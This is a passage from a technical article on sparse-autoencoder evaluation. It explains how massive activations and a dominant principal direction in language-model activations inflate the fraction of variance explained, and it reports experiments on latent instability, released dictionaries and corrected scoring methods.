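Setting the same number of middling values to zero did no harm. These two models therefore depend on the massive activations being present, but not measurably on how they vary between texts. In this respect, the activations resemble the constant, or bias, that a linear layer adds to its output. Their variation is small relative to their mean but large in absolute terms. A standard deviation of 141 means a variance of about 20,000, far more than that of all the ordinary coordinates combined, yet removing this variation left perplexity unchanged.

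Some models depend less on their massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting them to zero moderately harms Falcon-7B and apparently does no harm to Falcon-2-11B. It found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm.

Delisle and Tan ran a related test on PC1 by replacing each token's value along it with the average across texts for that token's position. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss stayed at 2.60, whereas using a single average for all positions raised it to 4.61. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because Qwen also has massive activations on tokens whose position varies between texts, which averaging by position doesn't preserve.

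### How massive activations arise

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations of Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones. The large values persist because later layers only add to the residual stream, and most add amounts hundreds of times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the large values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

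Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the first token's values grow several hundredfold at once. They report a single such layer across model families, a pattern that is common but probably not universal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two source blocks for Qwen2.5-7B, and Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the values build up in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B.

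Within the source layer, a single number can control whether massive activations appear. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified such a gating coordinate in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Together with the work of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, their results for LLaMA-3.2-1B suggest the following sequence:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a particular direction.
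2. The layer normalises the vector before the feed-forward part. On the first token of one example, coordinate 894 is then 8.8, while every other coordinate is below 2 in magnitude. On the other tokens, coordinate 894 is about 1 or less.
3. Each hidden unit of the feed-forward part multiplies two weighted sums of its input. When coordinate 894 is large, both sums grow in proportion to it, so their product grows with its square.
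4. One hidden unit, number 1417, responds far more strongly than the others. Its output weights are concentrated on a few coordinates of the residual stream, which receive values of up to about 400.

Mao and colleagues tested the role of coordinate 894 by feeding the layer random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they put the largest number in coordinate 894, but not in either of two other coordinates. A large value in coordinate 894 can therefore produce massive activations even when the input has no meaning.

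The two groups disagree about step 3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that the threshold function inside the feed-forward part has almost no effect on these tokens. Mao and colleagues found that this was approximately true in only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B. In Mao and colleagues' derivation, the output still grows with the square of the gating coordinate, but hidden units with a negative gate contribute nothing. Explaining some models may require several gating coordinates.

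The first step explains why position matters more than meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of the input. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of tokens developed massive activations there but rarely did elsewhere. Full stops and newlines can develop them in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

Which coordinates develop massive activations depends partly on chance in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed. In the standard copy, the three largest coordinates on the sink token are 357, 130 and 966, and they are already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. No coordinate is in the top three of more than one copy. A list of outlier dimensions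 from one trained model should therefore not be reused for another, even one with the same architecture.

Their size depends on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a model's weights. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size falls roughly with the square root of weight decay. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, the largest value was 12,275, compared with 3,818 in an otherwise identical model trained with it. The square of the largest value was about ten times as large, but perplexity was only slightly worse, at 10.4 instead of 10.1. Two models of similar quality can therefore have very different variances, so the same absolute error gives them different FVEs.

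### The link to attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually attention sinks, which receive much of the attention although they carry little meaning. The connection comes from normalisation, in which the model divides a token's vector by its length before each attention calculation. On a token with massive activations, a few huge coordinates account for almost all of that length, so the division shrinks the other coordinates to nearly zero. The attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others, therefore receive almost the same vector for all such tokens. A head can learn to direct its attention to this vector by default.

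Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to retrieve still has to attend to some token. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, sink tokens contribute almost nothing when a head attends to them, which effectively switches the head off. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, sink tokens add nearly the same vector to every token.

The order in which massive activations and sinks appear fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. Interventions also support the account. Mao and colleagues changed only the gating coordinate of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, testing the change on ten sentences. With the original value of 8.8, this token drew 89% of the attention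 in the next layer. With values below about −7.5, the massive activations disappeared and the token's share of attention fell to 46%. In LLaMA3-8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the start token, and the sinks disappeared completely.

But a model can have sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalisation. Adding a normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Another design had a largest activation of only 153 and a sink measure of 61.0%. Neither had a higher perplexity than the standard model. Sun, Chen and colleagues eliminated massive activations from a small GPT-2, without loss of performance, by giving its attention heads explicit constants to attend to. Massive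 activations therefore seem to be how standard transformers produce sinks, not something that language modelling requires. A dictionary that reconstructs massive activations well has captured something the model uses, but this is little evidence that it has captured the content of the text.

### Why sequence length matters

Suppose one token in each sequence has a vector r times as long as each of the others. In a sequence of T tokens, that token accounts for r²/(r² + T − 1) of the total squared length. For r = 100, its shares are as follows.

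| Tokens per sequence | Squared length of the long token | Squared length of all others | Share of the long token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,000 | 127 | 98.7% |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 1,023 | 90.7% |
| 8,192 | 10,000 | 8,191 | 55.0% |

Centring hardly changes these shares. If the long vector is the same in every sequence and the others average to zero, the long vector's share of the variance is r²/(r² + T). All three rows use the same model and the same vector for each type of token. They differ only in the number of ordinary tokens per token with a long vector.

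A theorem by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues gives a lower bound on the main direction's share of the uncentred total. If c is the long token's squared length divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, that share is at least c/(c + 1), and more if the other vectors partly align with the long one. At 128 tokens, c is 10,000/127, or about 79, so the bound is again 98.7%. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured values almost equal the bound, so the long token's direction is practically the main direction of the data.

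Measurements on real text show the same effect of sequence length. For Pythia-160M at layer 6, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 87.6% of the variance with 128-token inputs, 66.6% with 512 and 33.0% with 2,049. If high-norm tokens contribute a fixed amount of variance to each sequence, the ratio of PC1's share to the remaining share should be inversely proportional to length. Multiplying that ratio by length gives about 905, 1,022 and 1,011, which is close to constant, as expected. The formula fits even though the first token is not the only one responsible. PC1 still holds 80.0% of the variance at 128 tokens and 55.0% at 512 when that token is excluded.

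PC1's share depends on how long the texts actually are, not on the software's token limit. In another test, Delisle and Tan raised the limit for the same model from 128 to 512 tokens, but PC1's share fell only from 92.4% to 91.1%. The texts were separate paragraphs, most of them short, so the higher limit added only about a third more tokens.

### A detection procedure

These checks need only a sample of activations, which should be the one used to compute the FVE or one prepared in exactly the same way. The sample should include each token's position, its text and whether it is a special token. It should exclude padding, the filler that brings short texts to a common length.

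1. Plot the length of each token's vector against its position on a logarithmic scale. List the longest vectors with their tokens, and express each length as a multiple of the median.
2. Compute the variance of each coordinate, divide by the total variance, and list the ten largest shares with their coordinate numbers.
3. Compute PC1's share of the variance and the participation ratio.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without the first token, then without any special tokens, and then without every token more than ten times as long as the median.
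5. Repeat the procedure at several layers if the study compares layers.

Relative measures work better here than fixed thresholds. McClendon and colleagues point out that the cut-off of 100 doesn't suit small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. A useful reference for a coordinate's share of the variance is 1/d, the share each of d coordinates would have if their variances were equal. For 4,096 coordinates, this is 0.024%. In one check, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) treats any coordinate with more than 5% of the variance as an outlier.

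The participation ratio estimates how many directions the variance is effectively spread over. With λᵢ for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix,

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. You can calculate it without finding the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, because their sum is the total variance and the sum of their squares is the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

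The participation ratio (PR) also limits PC1's share of the variance, w₁. The squared shares of all the principal components add up to 1/PR. This sum is at least w₁² and at most w₁, so w₁ lies between 1/PR and 1/√PR. A ratio of 1.5 puts PC1's share between 67% and 82%, and a ratio of 43 puts it between 2% and 15%.

### Reading the results

Reblitz-Richardson compared three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of text. The last column applies the limits above to his ratios.

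| Model | Largest coordinate share | Participation ratio | Implied share of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% (coordinate 458) | 1.0 | Above 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% (coordinate 788) | 1.5 | 67–82% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 2–15% |

In Qwen and Llama, a single direction has far more variance than any single coordinate. This happens when several coordinates have massive activations at once, in nearly fixed proportions, so that together they form one direction. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507. The first contributes about 74% of the sum of their squares and the second 26%. Listing each coordinate's share of variance can therefore understate how much one direction dominates, so the procedure includes the shares for both coordinates and directions.

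OLMo-3 has no such coordinate. Unlike Llama and Qwen, it normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalising block outputs suppresses massive activations, which may explain the difference, but a comparison of three models cannot establish the cause.

The participation ratio can be low even without massive activations. At the last control token before the model's answer, Reblitz-Richardson found a ratio of only 14.7 in OLMo-3, although the largest coordinate has just 0.2% of the variance. The ratio is low because the activations at that token vary in few directions. A small sample also lowers the ratio, which cannot exceed the number of tokens minus one.

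Repeating the analysis without the first token shows where the massive activations are. The next table gives PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer of several models, which Delisle and Tan measured on texts of up to 128 tokens. The start marker is a special token that some tokenisers put before the text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
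| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with start marker | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its start marker, practically all of PC1's dominance comes from the first token. Pythia, Qwen, and Llama without its start marker must have other tokens with massive activations. The small change in PC1's share of variance for Qwen is misleading, because a share close to 100% barely moves even when the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest changes a lot. PC1 had about 770 times as much variance as all the other components combined before the first token was excluded and about 310 times as much afterwards, so that token contributed more than half of PC1's dominance.

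For Gemma, removing the first position leaves PC1 with 66.7% of the variance, but removing all special tokens leaves it with 14.9%. In many texts, padding probably came before the start marker, so the marker was not at the first position of the array. It is safer to select the first real token of each text than the first position of the array.

Depth affects PC1's share of the variance as much as the choice of tokens does. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 5% of the variance at the input, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. Its share stays near 90% through layer 7, falls to 45% after layer 10, and is 6% after the final normalisation. SAEs trained on layers 1 and 3 are therefore scored against very different distributions of variance.

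A claim that a model has a dominant coordinate or direction is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the tokens and the text length. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share of the variance at a single layer ranges from 3% to 98% depending on the start marker and the first token. Where the share is high, the total FVE mostly measures how well a method reconstructs a few nearly constant vectors, so the other directions need a separate score.

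## Working out how much error a dominant direction hides

Delisle and Tan measured how much error a dominant PC1 can hide in ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. They ran each model on Wikipedia paragraphs from WikiText-103, cut to at most 128 tokens each, and took the activations from one middle layer. On these activations they trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token and four times as many latents as activation coordinates, usually with five random seeds per model. For nine of the models, they scored PC1 and the remaining directions separately on 200,000 tokens of test text.

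Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". The name is a convention and does not prove that the meaning of the text lies there.

### Splitting the error along PC1

Write v for the unit vector along PC1, e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error on one token, and c = x − x̄ for the centred activation. The error has a part along v, whose squared length is (v·e)², and a part e⊥ at right angles to v. The squared lengths of the two parts add up, so over all tokens

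Σ‖e‖² = Σ(v·e)² + Σ‖e⊥‖²

Let S = Σ‖c‖² be the total sum of squares. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, PC1 accounts for w₁S and the other directions for (1 − w₁)S. The FVU along PC1 is therefore Σ(v·e)² / (w₁S), and the content FVU is Σ‖e⊥‖² / ((1 − w₁)S). Dividing the equation above by S gives

FVU total = w₁ × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU content

For any reconstruction, the total fraction of variance explained is exactly the average of the fractions explained along each principal component, weighted by each component's share of the variance. When PC1 has 97% of the variance, the other components together have a weight of only 3%.

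If the SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is negligible and

FVU content / FVU total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

The right-hand side is the dominance factor. It is 10 when PC1 has 90% of the variance and 100 when PC1 has 99%.

This assumption is stricter than it looks, because the first term has to be small compared with the second, which may itself be tiny. In Qwen-2.5-7B the second term is about 0.00037, so an SAE that explained 99.963% of the variance along PC1 would have a first term of the same size, and the ratio would be half the dominance factor. Delisle and Tan's SAEs meet the assumption easily. Error along PC1 is less than 0.3% of their total error, and the dominance factor matches the measured ratio to within 0.2% in all nine models. Because the first term cannot be negative, total FVU / (1 − w₁) is always an upper limit on content FVU, and it overstates content FVU when the assumption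 fails.

Anyone who has the activations can avoid the assumption and compute content FVU directly:

FVU content = (Σ‖e‖² − Σ(v·e)²) / (Σ‖c‖² − Σ(v·c)²)

This takes two dot products per token once v is known. The denominator can be a small difference between two very large numbers, so the sums need double precision.

### Qwen-2.5-7B and three other models

Suppose the total variance of Qwen's activations is 100,000 units. PC1 has 99.888% of it, or 99,888 units, which leaves 112 for all the other directions. The SAE's total FVU is 0.00037, so its error is 37 units, nearly all of it outside PC1. The content FVU is therefore about 37/112, or 0.33. This is about 890 times the total FVU, close to the dominance factor of 1/0.00112 = 893.

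A reconstruction that copied PC1 exactly and predicted the mean in every other direction would have an FVE of 99.888%. The SAE's FVE is 99.963%, which is 67% of the possible improvement over that reconstruction. Content FVE is therefore effectively an incremental FVE with PC1 as the baseline.

The calculation needs an unrounded w₁. A share reported as 99.9% could be anything from 99.85% to 99.95%, which corresponds to a dominance factor between 667 and 2,000. The share must also be computed on the same tokens as the total FVU.

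| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.850% | 0.00443 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.738% | 0.00833 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.286% | 0.06668 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Qwen's SAEs are the best of the four by total FVU but the worst by content FVU. Gemma's are by far the worst by total FVU, at 180 times Qwen's, but second best by content FVU. Total FVE is therefore useless for comparing SAEs across these models, or across layers of one model if PC1's share of the variance differs between them.

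Comparisons at a single layer are safer because the dominance factor depends only on the activations. It is the same for every SAE scored on the same tokens, as long as each one rebuilds PC1 well. When Delisle and Tan halved and doubled the number of latents for GPT-2, the ratio stayed at 22.1, and the SAEs ranked in the same order by total and content FVU.

### Why many sets of latents can rebuild PC1

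Suppose an activation is (100, 0), where the first coordinate lies along PC1 and the second along a direction at right angles to it. One latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 100 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with strength 100, also reconstruct it because their second coordinates cancel. Other angles work too, and in a real model the second coordinate could lie along any of the many directions at right angles to PC1.

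A TopK SAE's training loss is the same for all these solutions, because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. Delisle and Tan prove that a single isolated direction has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind, and that two SAEs can reconstruct it perfectly with latents that hardly resemble each other. The solution an SAE reaches then depends on its random starting directions.

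In the trained SAEs, Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents per model, which they call tiles, that are partly aligned with PC1 and together reconstruct it. Tiles make up about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of them recur in a second training run. Half of the ten dictionaries also have at least one latent that points almost exactly along PC1, and such latents recur in every run.

The tiles take up capacity that the SAE could use for other directions. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents are at least slightly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, leaving about one for everything else. In Qwen, these tokens are 1.9% of the sample but contribute about a quarter of the error outside PC1. A dominant direction can therefore increase the reconstruction error as well as hide it.

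The proof covers one isolated direction, and real SAEs have less freedom. Delisle and Tan took trained SAEs from eight models and retrained only the PC1-aligned latents from 40 random starts. None of the retrained sets came within 1% of the original set's reconstruction error after the same number of training steps. The PC1-aligned latents seem to adapt to the rest of the dictionary, so another set can't simply replace them. But whole SAEs trained from different seeds perform about equally well. Across five GPT-2 runs, content FVU averaged 0.139 with a standard deviation of 0.0003.

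### Why removing one latent does so much damage

Researchers often rank latents by ablation. They set one latent's strength to zero, run the rest of the model on the changed reconstruction, and record how much the prediction loss rises. In the two-latent example, removing the first latent leaves (50, −87). The second coordinate should be 0, so −87 is an enormous error if ordinary values there are around 1. Removing both latents gives (0, 0), which loses PC1 but leaves the second coordinate correct. So removing one latent can add a large error in directions that the SAE had reconstructed well.

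Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only part of what each latent contributes. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats per predicted token, for the 50 most important latents in one Qwen SAE.

| What they removed | One latent at a time, effects summed | All 50 latents together |
|---|---|---|
| The whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| The part along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| The part outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

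When the latents are removed one at a time, nearly all the damage comes from losing the part outside PC1, because the remaining latents' contributions there no longer cancel out. When all 50 are removed together, much of what they contributed outside PC1 disappears along with what cancelled it, so most of the damage comes from losing PC1. The same explanation fits GPT-2, where removing only the parts outside PC1, one latent at a time, reproduces 97.5% of the damage. It fits Llama-3.1-8B less well, since the same test reproduces 71% of the damage there.

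A latent's ablation score can therefore be high because the latent helps to balance others, even if it represents nothing in particular. Descriptions of these latents are also poor. For the 100 highest-ranked latents in the Qwen SAE, the automated interpretability score (AUROC) was 0.52 when one language model wrote the descriptions and 0.59 when another did. For 100 random latents, the scores were 0.79 and 0.76.

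### How few of the most important latents recur

Dictionaries vary between training runs even without a dominant direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Ideally, the latents that matter most to the model would be the most reproducible.

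Delisle and Tan found the opposite in most of their models. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. The table gives the average share of latents that recur in another run. The last column is for SAEs trained with a penalty on activation strength instead of a fixed number of active latents.

| Model | All latents, TopK | Top 50, TopK | Top 50, strength penalty |
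|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 56% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 90% | 95% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents have no counterpart in another run, while about 27 of 50 chosen at random have none. Gemma, where PC1 has the smallest share of the variance, shows no such reversal. Llama is an intermediate case because its massive activations occur mainly on the start marker, so its tiles are active on few other tokens. The table ranks only the 1,500 latents with the largest mean squared strength, and ranking every latent in use lowers Llama's top-50 sharing to 39.5%.

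The problem is confined to the top of the ranking, since across whole dictionaries more important latents are slightly more reproducible in every model. The problem also depends on how one measures importance. In GPT-2, leaving the prediction at the first token out of the loss raises top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Replacing each active latent's strength with another value it takes elsewhere, instead of with zero, raises sharing to 83%. The same replacement gives only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen, so zeroing explains only part of the instability.

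A larger study of GPT-2 seems at first to contradict these results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7, also with 64 active latents. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Removing unstable latents barely changed the FVE or the prediction loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

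The two studies probably scored different kinds of activations. Gerasimov and colleagues report an FVE of 0.892, while Delisle and Tan, using the same pooled, centred formula, report a total FVE of 0.996 for GPT-2 at the neighbouring layer. An FVE as low as 0.892 would be surprising if PC1 had 97% of the variance, but it is close to Delisle and Tan's content FVE of 0.86. Gerasimov and colleagues' sample therefore probably contained few tokens with massive activations, and without those tokens the important latents are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents at random from each group, which would dilute the effect of a small number of tiles.

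Their study suggests that PC1 is one case of a wider problem. They built artificial activations from 80 directions spread over a 32-dimensional space and another 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. When several latents occupy the same low-dimensional region, different runs can divide it differently. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that separating out PC1 stabilises the top latents but leaves between 44% and 68% of the whole dictionary shared across runs.

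### Adding a penalty on strength

In the example above, the aligned latent needs a strength of 100, while the pair needs a total of 200. A penalty on the sum of the strengths should therefore favour latents aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan tested this by adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, with five seeds at each level.

| Penalty weight | Top-50 sharing | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
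|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 0.00484 | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 0.00482 | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 0.00482 | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 0.00483 | 0.1387 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction error, but very different reproducibility. Checking whether the important latents depend on the random seed therefore requires a second training run, because neither total nor content FVU measures this.

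With the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, whereas the simple example predicts that a single aligned latent would replace them. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred in other runs. The penalty evidently makes the SAE's choice of latents more reproducible, but the example does not fully explain how.

Independent GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues support the stabilising effect. Only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an SAE with a strength penalty and no fixed L0, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but FVE was also lower, at 0.833 instead of 0.892. The penalty's weight must also be chosen carefully. In another of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, which limited the size of each training update, a weight of 0.3 left almost no latents active and resulted in a content FVU of 1.

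### Publicly released dictionaries

Most interpretability researchers use SAEs that others have trained, so it matters whether those SAEs have the same problem. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for 50 released dictionaries on WikiText, in 128-token sequences.

| Collection | Model | Dictionaries | Range of ratios | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 24 | 1.04–1.56 | 1.05 |
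| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 12 | 1.35–2.20 | 2.10 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 1.02–1.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen Scope | Qwen3 8B | 6 | 4–220 | 98.8 |

The low ratios come largely from the choice of tokens and units. For the Gemma and Llama collections, Delisle and Tan left out start and end markers, following the releases' conventions. Llama Scope's ratio at layer 16 is 1.02, while Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for the same layer have a ratio of 30.6 with the start marker included. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation to a standard length before encoding it, and the ratio of 1.03 is for these rescaled activations. One of these SAEs has a ratio of 10.9 in the original units.

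The Qwen Scope ratios need the opposite caution. Its developers removed activations with extreme lengths before training, but the table includes them, so the ratios partly measure how well the SAEs reconstruct inputs outside their training range. At layer 7, total FVU is above 1, so the SAEs do worse than predicting the mean. The dominance factor also overestimates the ratios there. PC1 has 99.71% of the variance, which implies a ratio of about 345, but the measured ratios are 175 and 220 because the SAEs reconstruct PC1 badly too.

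Delisle and Tan scored a released SAE for Pythia-160M on sequences of three lengths, and their results show how much the figures depend on text length.

| Tokens per sequence | Total FVE | Content FVE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.6% | 80.6% | 8.1 |
| 512 | 93.7% | 81.1% | 3.0 |
| 2,049 | 88.1% | 82.2% | 1.5 |

Total FVE falls by nearly ten percentage points as the sequences get longer, although the SAE reconstructs the content slightly better. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the SAE performs poorly on long texts.

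### A vision model with and without registers

Image models can have a dominant direction too. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, produces very long vectors on some background patches and uses them to store intermediate results. Register tokens are extra tokens where the model can store these results instead. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on layer 8 patch activations from models with and without registers, using an average of 32 active latents.

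| Version | PC1's share | Total FVE | Content FVE | FVU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 98.7% | 65.7% | 26.2 |
| Register added after training, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 91.5% | 65.1% | 4.1 |
| Register added after training, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 58.5% | 57.1% | 1.03 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 57.2% | 55.9% | 1.03 |

The middle rows use the standard model without retraining. Delisle and Tan added one token and moved the output of the neurons most active on high-norm patches into that token. Redirecting 50 neurons lowers total FVE by 40 percentage points but content FVE by only 9, so most of the drop in total FVE comes from removing a direction that was easy to reconstruct.

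The experiment used only 512 training images and 128 test images, and it extends the finding about hidden error to vision but not the finding about unstable latents. Delisle and Tan did not rank the vision latents by importance, and a smaller share of the whole dictionary recurred with registers (14% to 16% for the last two rows) than without them (29%).

### How far the results reach

The variance split is algebra and needs no replication, but the size of the hidden error has to be measured, because it depends on the layer, the tokens and the SAE. Delisle and Tan studied mostly one middle layer per model, where massive activations tend to be strongest. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, so the dominance factor is 1.12, and 96% of the top 50 latents recur. Their texts were short, which raises PC1's share, and their SAEs were small, with 3,072 latents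 for GPT-2 compared with at least 32,000 in OpenAI's. Larger SAEs usually leave less content error, so the 33% for Qwen is not a general estimate of what SAEs miss.

Treating everything outside PC1 as content is reasonable for these models but imprecise. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on four text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. Removing PC1 from the activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models. With PC1 alone, average accuracy was 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. But PC1 does carry some information. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it lowered the R² from 0.55 to 0.19 for predicting how surprising the next token is. This may be because PC1 marks the start of the text, where the next token is hard to guess.

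The remaining variance still reflects more than the text's meaning. It can include position, which strongly affects GPT-2's middle layers, and whatever massive activations contribute outside PC1. GPT-2's content FVE of 86% may therefore still overstate how well the SAE captures that meaning.

All these measurements come from one research group, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a reply or replication. Two other works report related problems. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that R² in middle layers rises with model size because activation variance grows, even though the SAEs preserve the models' behaviour less well. Simon, Adams and Zou (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that coordinates whose mean is large relative to their variation can leave many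 latents permanently inactive. With the same settings, the inactive share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to over 70% in the protein model AlphaFold3. This problem comes from the mean of the activations, not their variance, so it supports the general concern about outliers but doesn't confirm Delisle and Tan's figures.

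## Correcting the score, and what variance still does not show

Several corrections keep a few huge values from dominating the FVE. The simplest ones change only the scoring, while the most laborious one requires training a new SAE.

### Leaving out tokens

The easiest correction is to score only ordinary tokens. Excluding the first position is enough in Llama-3.1-8B with its start marker, where PC1's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%. It is not enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%. Excluding tokens whose vector norm exceeds a limit removes those with massive activations at any position.

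Delisle and Tan applied such a limit to the Qwen Scope SAEs, whose developers did not state the cut-off they used in training. They excluded activations more than five times as long as the median, which removed about 0.8% of the sample. The table shows results for SAEs with 50 active latents, before and after the exclusion.

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | FVE | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
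|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% → 2.9% | −0.02 → 0.76 | 175 → 1.03 |
| 18 | 99.1% → 2.5% | 0.77 → 0.67 | 92 → 1.03 |
| 30 | 75.0% → 7.9% | 0.93 → 0.72 | 4.0 → 1.09 |

The correction can move the FVE in either direction. At layer 7, the SAE had failed badly on the long activations, so removing them raised the score. At layers 18 and 30, it had reconstructed PC1 fairly well on those tokens, which had inflated the score. The cut-off can matter too. At layer 30, a limit of 20 times the median excluded almost nothing and left the ratio at 4.0.

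Excluding the long tokens corrects the score only if the mean is also recomputed. Suppose a fraction p of tokens are long and have the value v along PC1, while the rest have the value zero. The overall mean is then pv, so each ordinary token is a distance pv from that mean, even though the ordinary tokens don't vary along PC1. The squared offset, p²v², is p/(1 − p) times PC1's original variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 1.9% of tokens are long and PC1 has about 890 times as much variance as all other components combined, so the squared offset alone is still about 17 times the variance of those other components.

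Delisle and Tan's scores for ordinary tokens show this effect because they measure distances from the mean of all training tokens. In Qwen, content FVU is still 21 times total FVU, while this calculation predicts 18 times. In GPT-2, the measured and predicted ratios are both 1.4.

A paper that uses this correction should report the exclusion rule, the share of tokens removed, and the FVE with and without those tokens. The corrected FVE applies only to the tokens that remain.

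### Normalising each token

Another option is to keep every token but divide each centred activation and its reconstruction error by that activation's length. Every activation then has squared length 1, and the squared error eₙ becomes eₙ/dₙ. Dividing the summed squared errors by the summed squared lengths gives exactly the per-token score. If 1% of tokens have massive activations, they now contribute 1% of the total squared length.

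Normalising doesn't change the proportions within a vector, so it cannot correct for a coordinate that is large on most tokens. It also doesn't correct the offset in the mean. In Qwen, this offset makes up about 95% of an ordinary activation's squared distance from the overall mean, both before and after normalising. Computing the mean from ordinary tokens avoids the offset.

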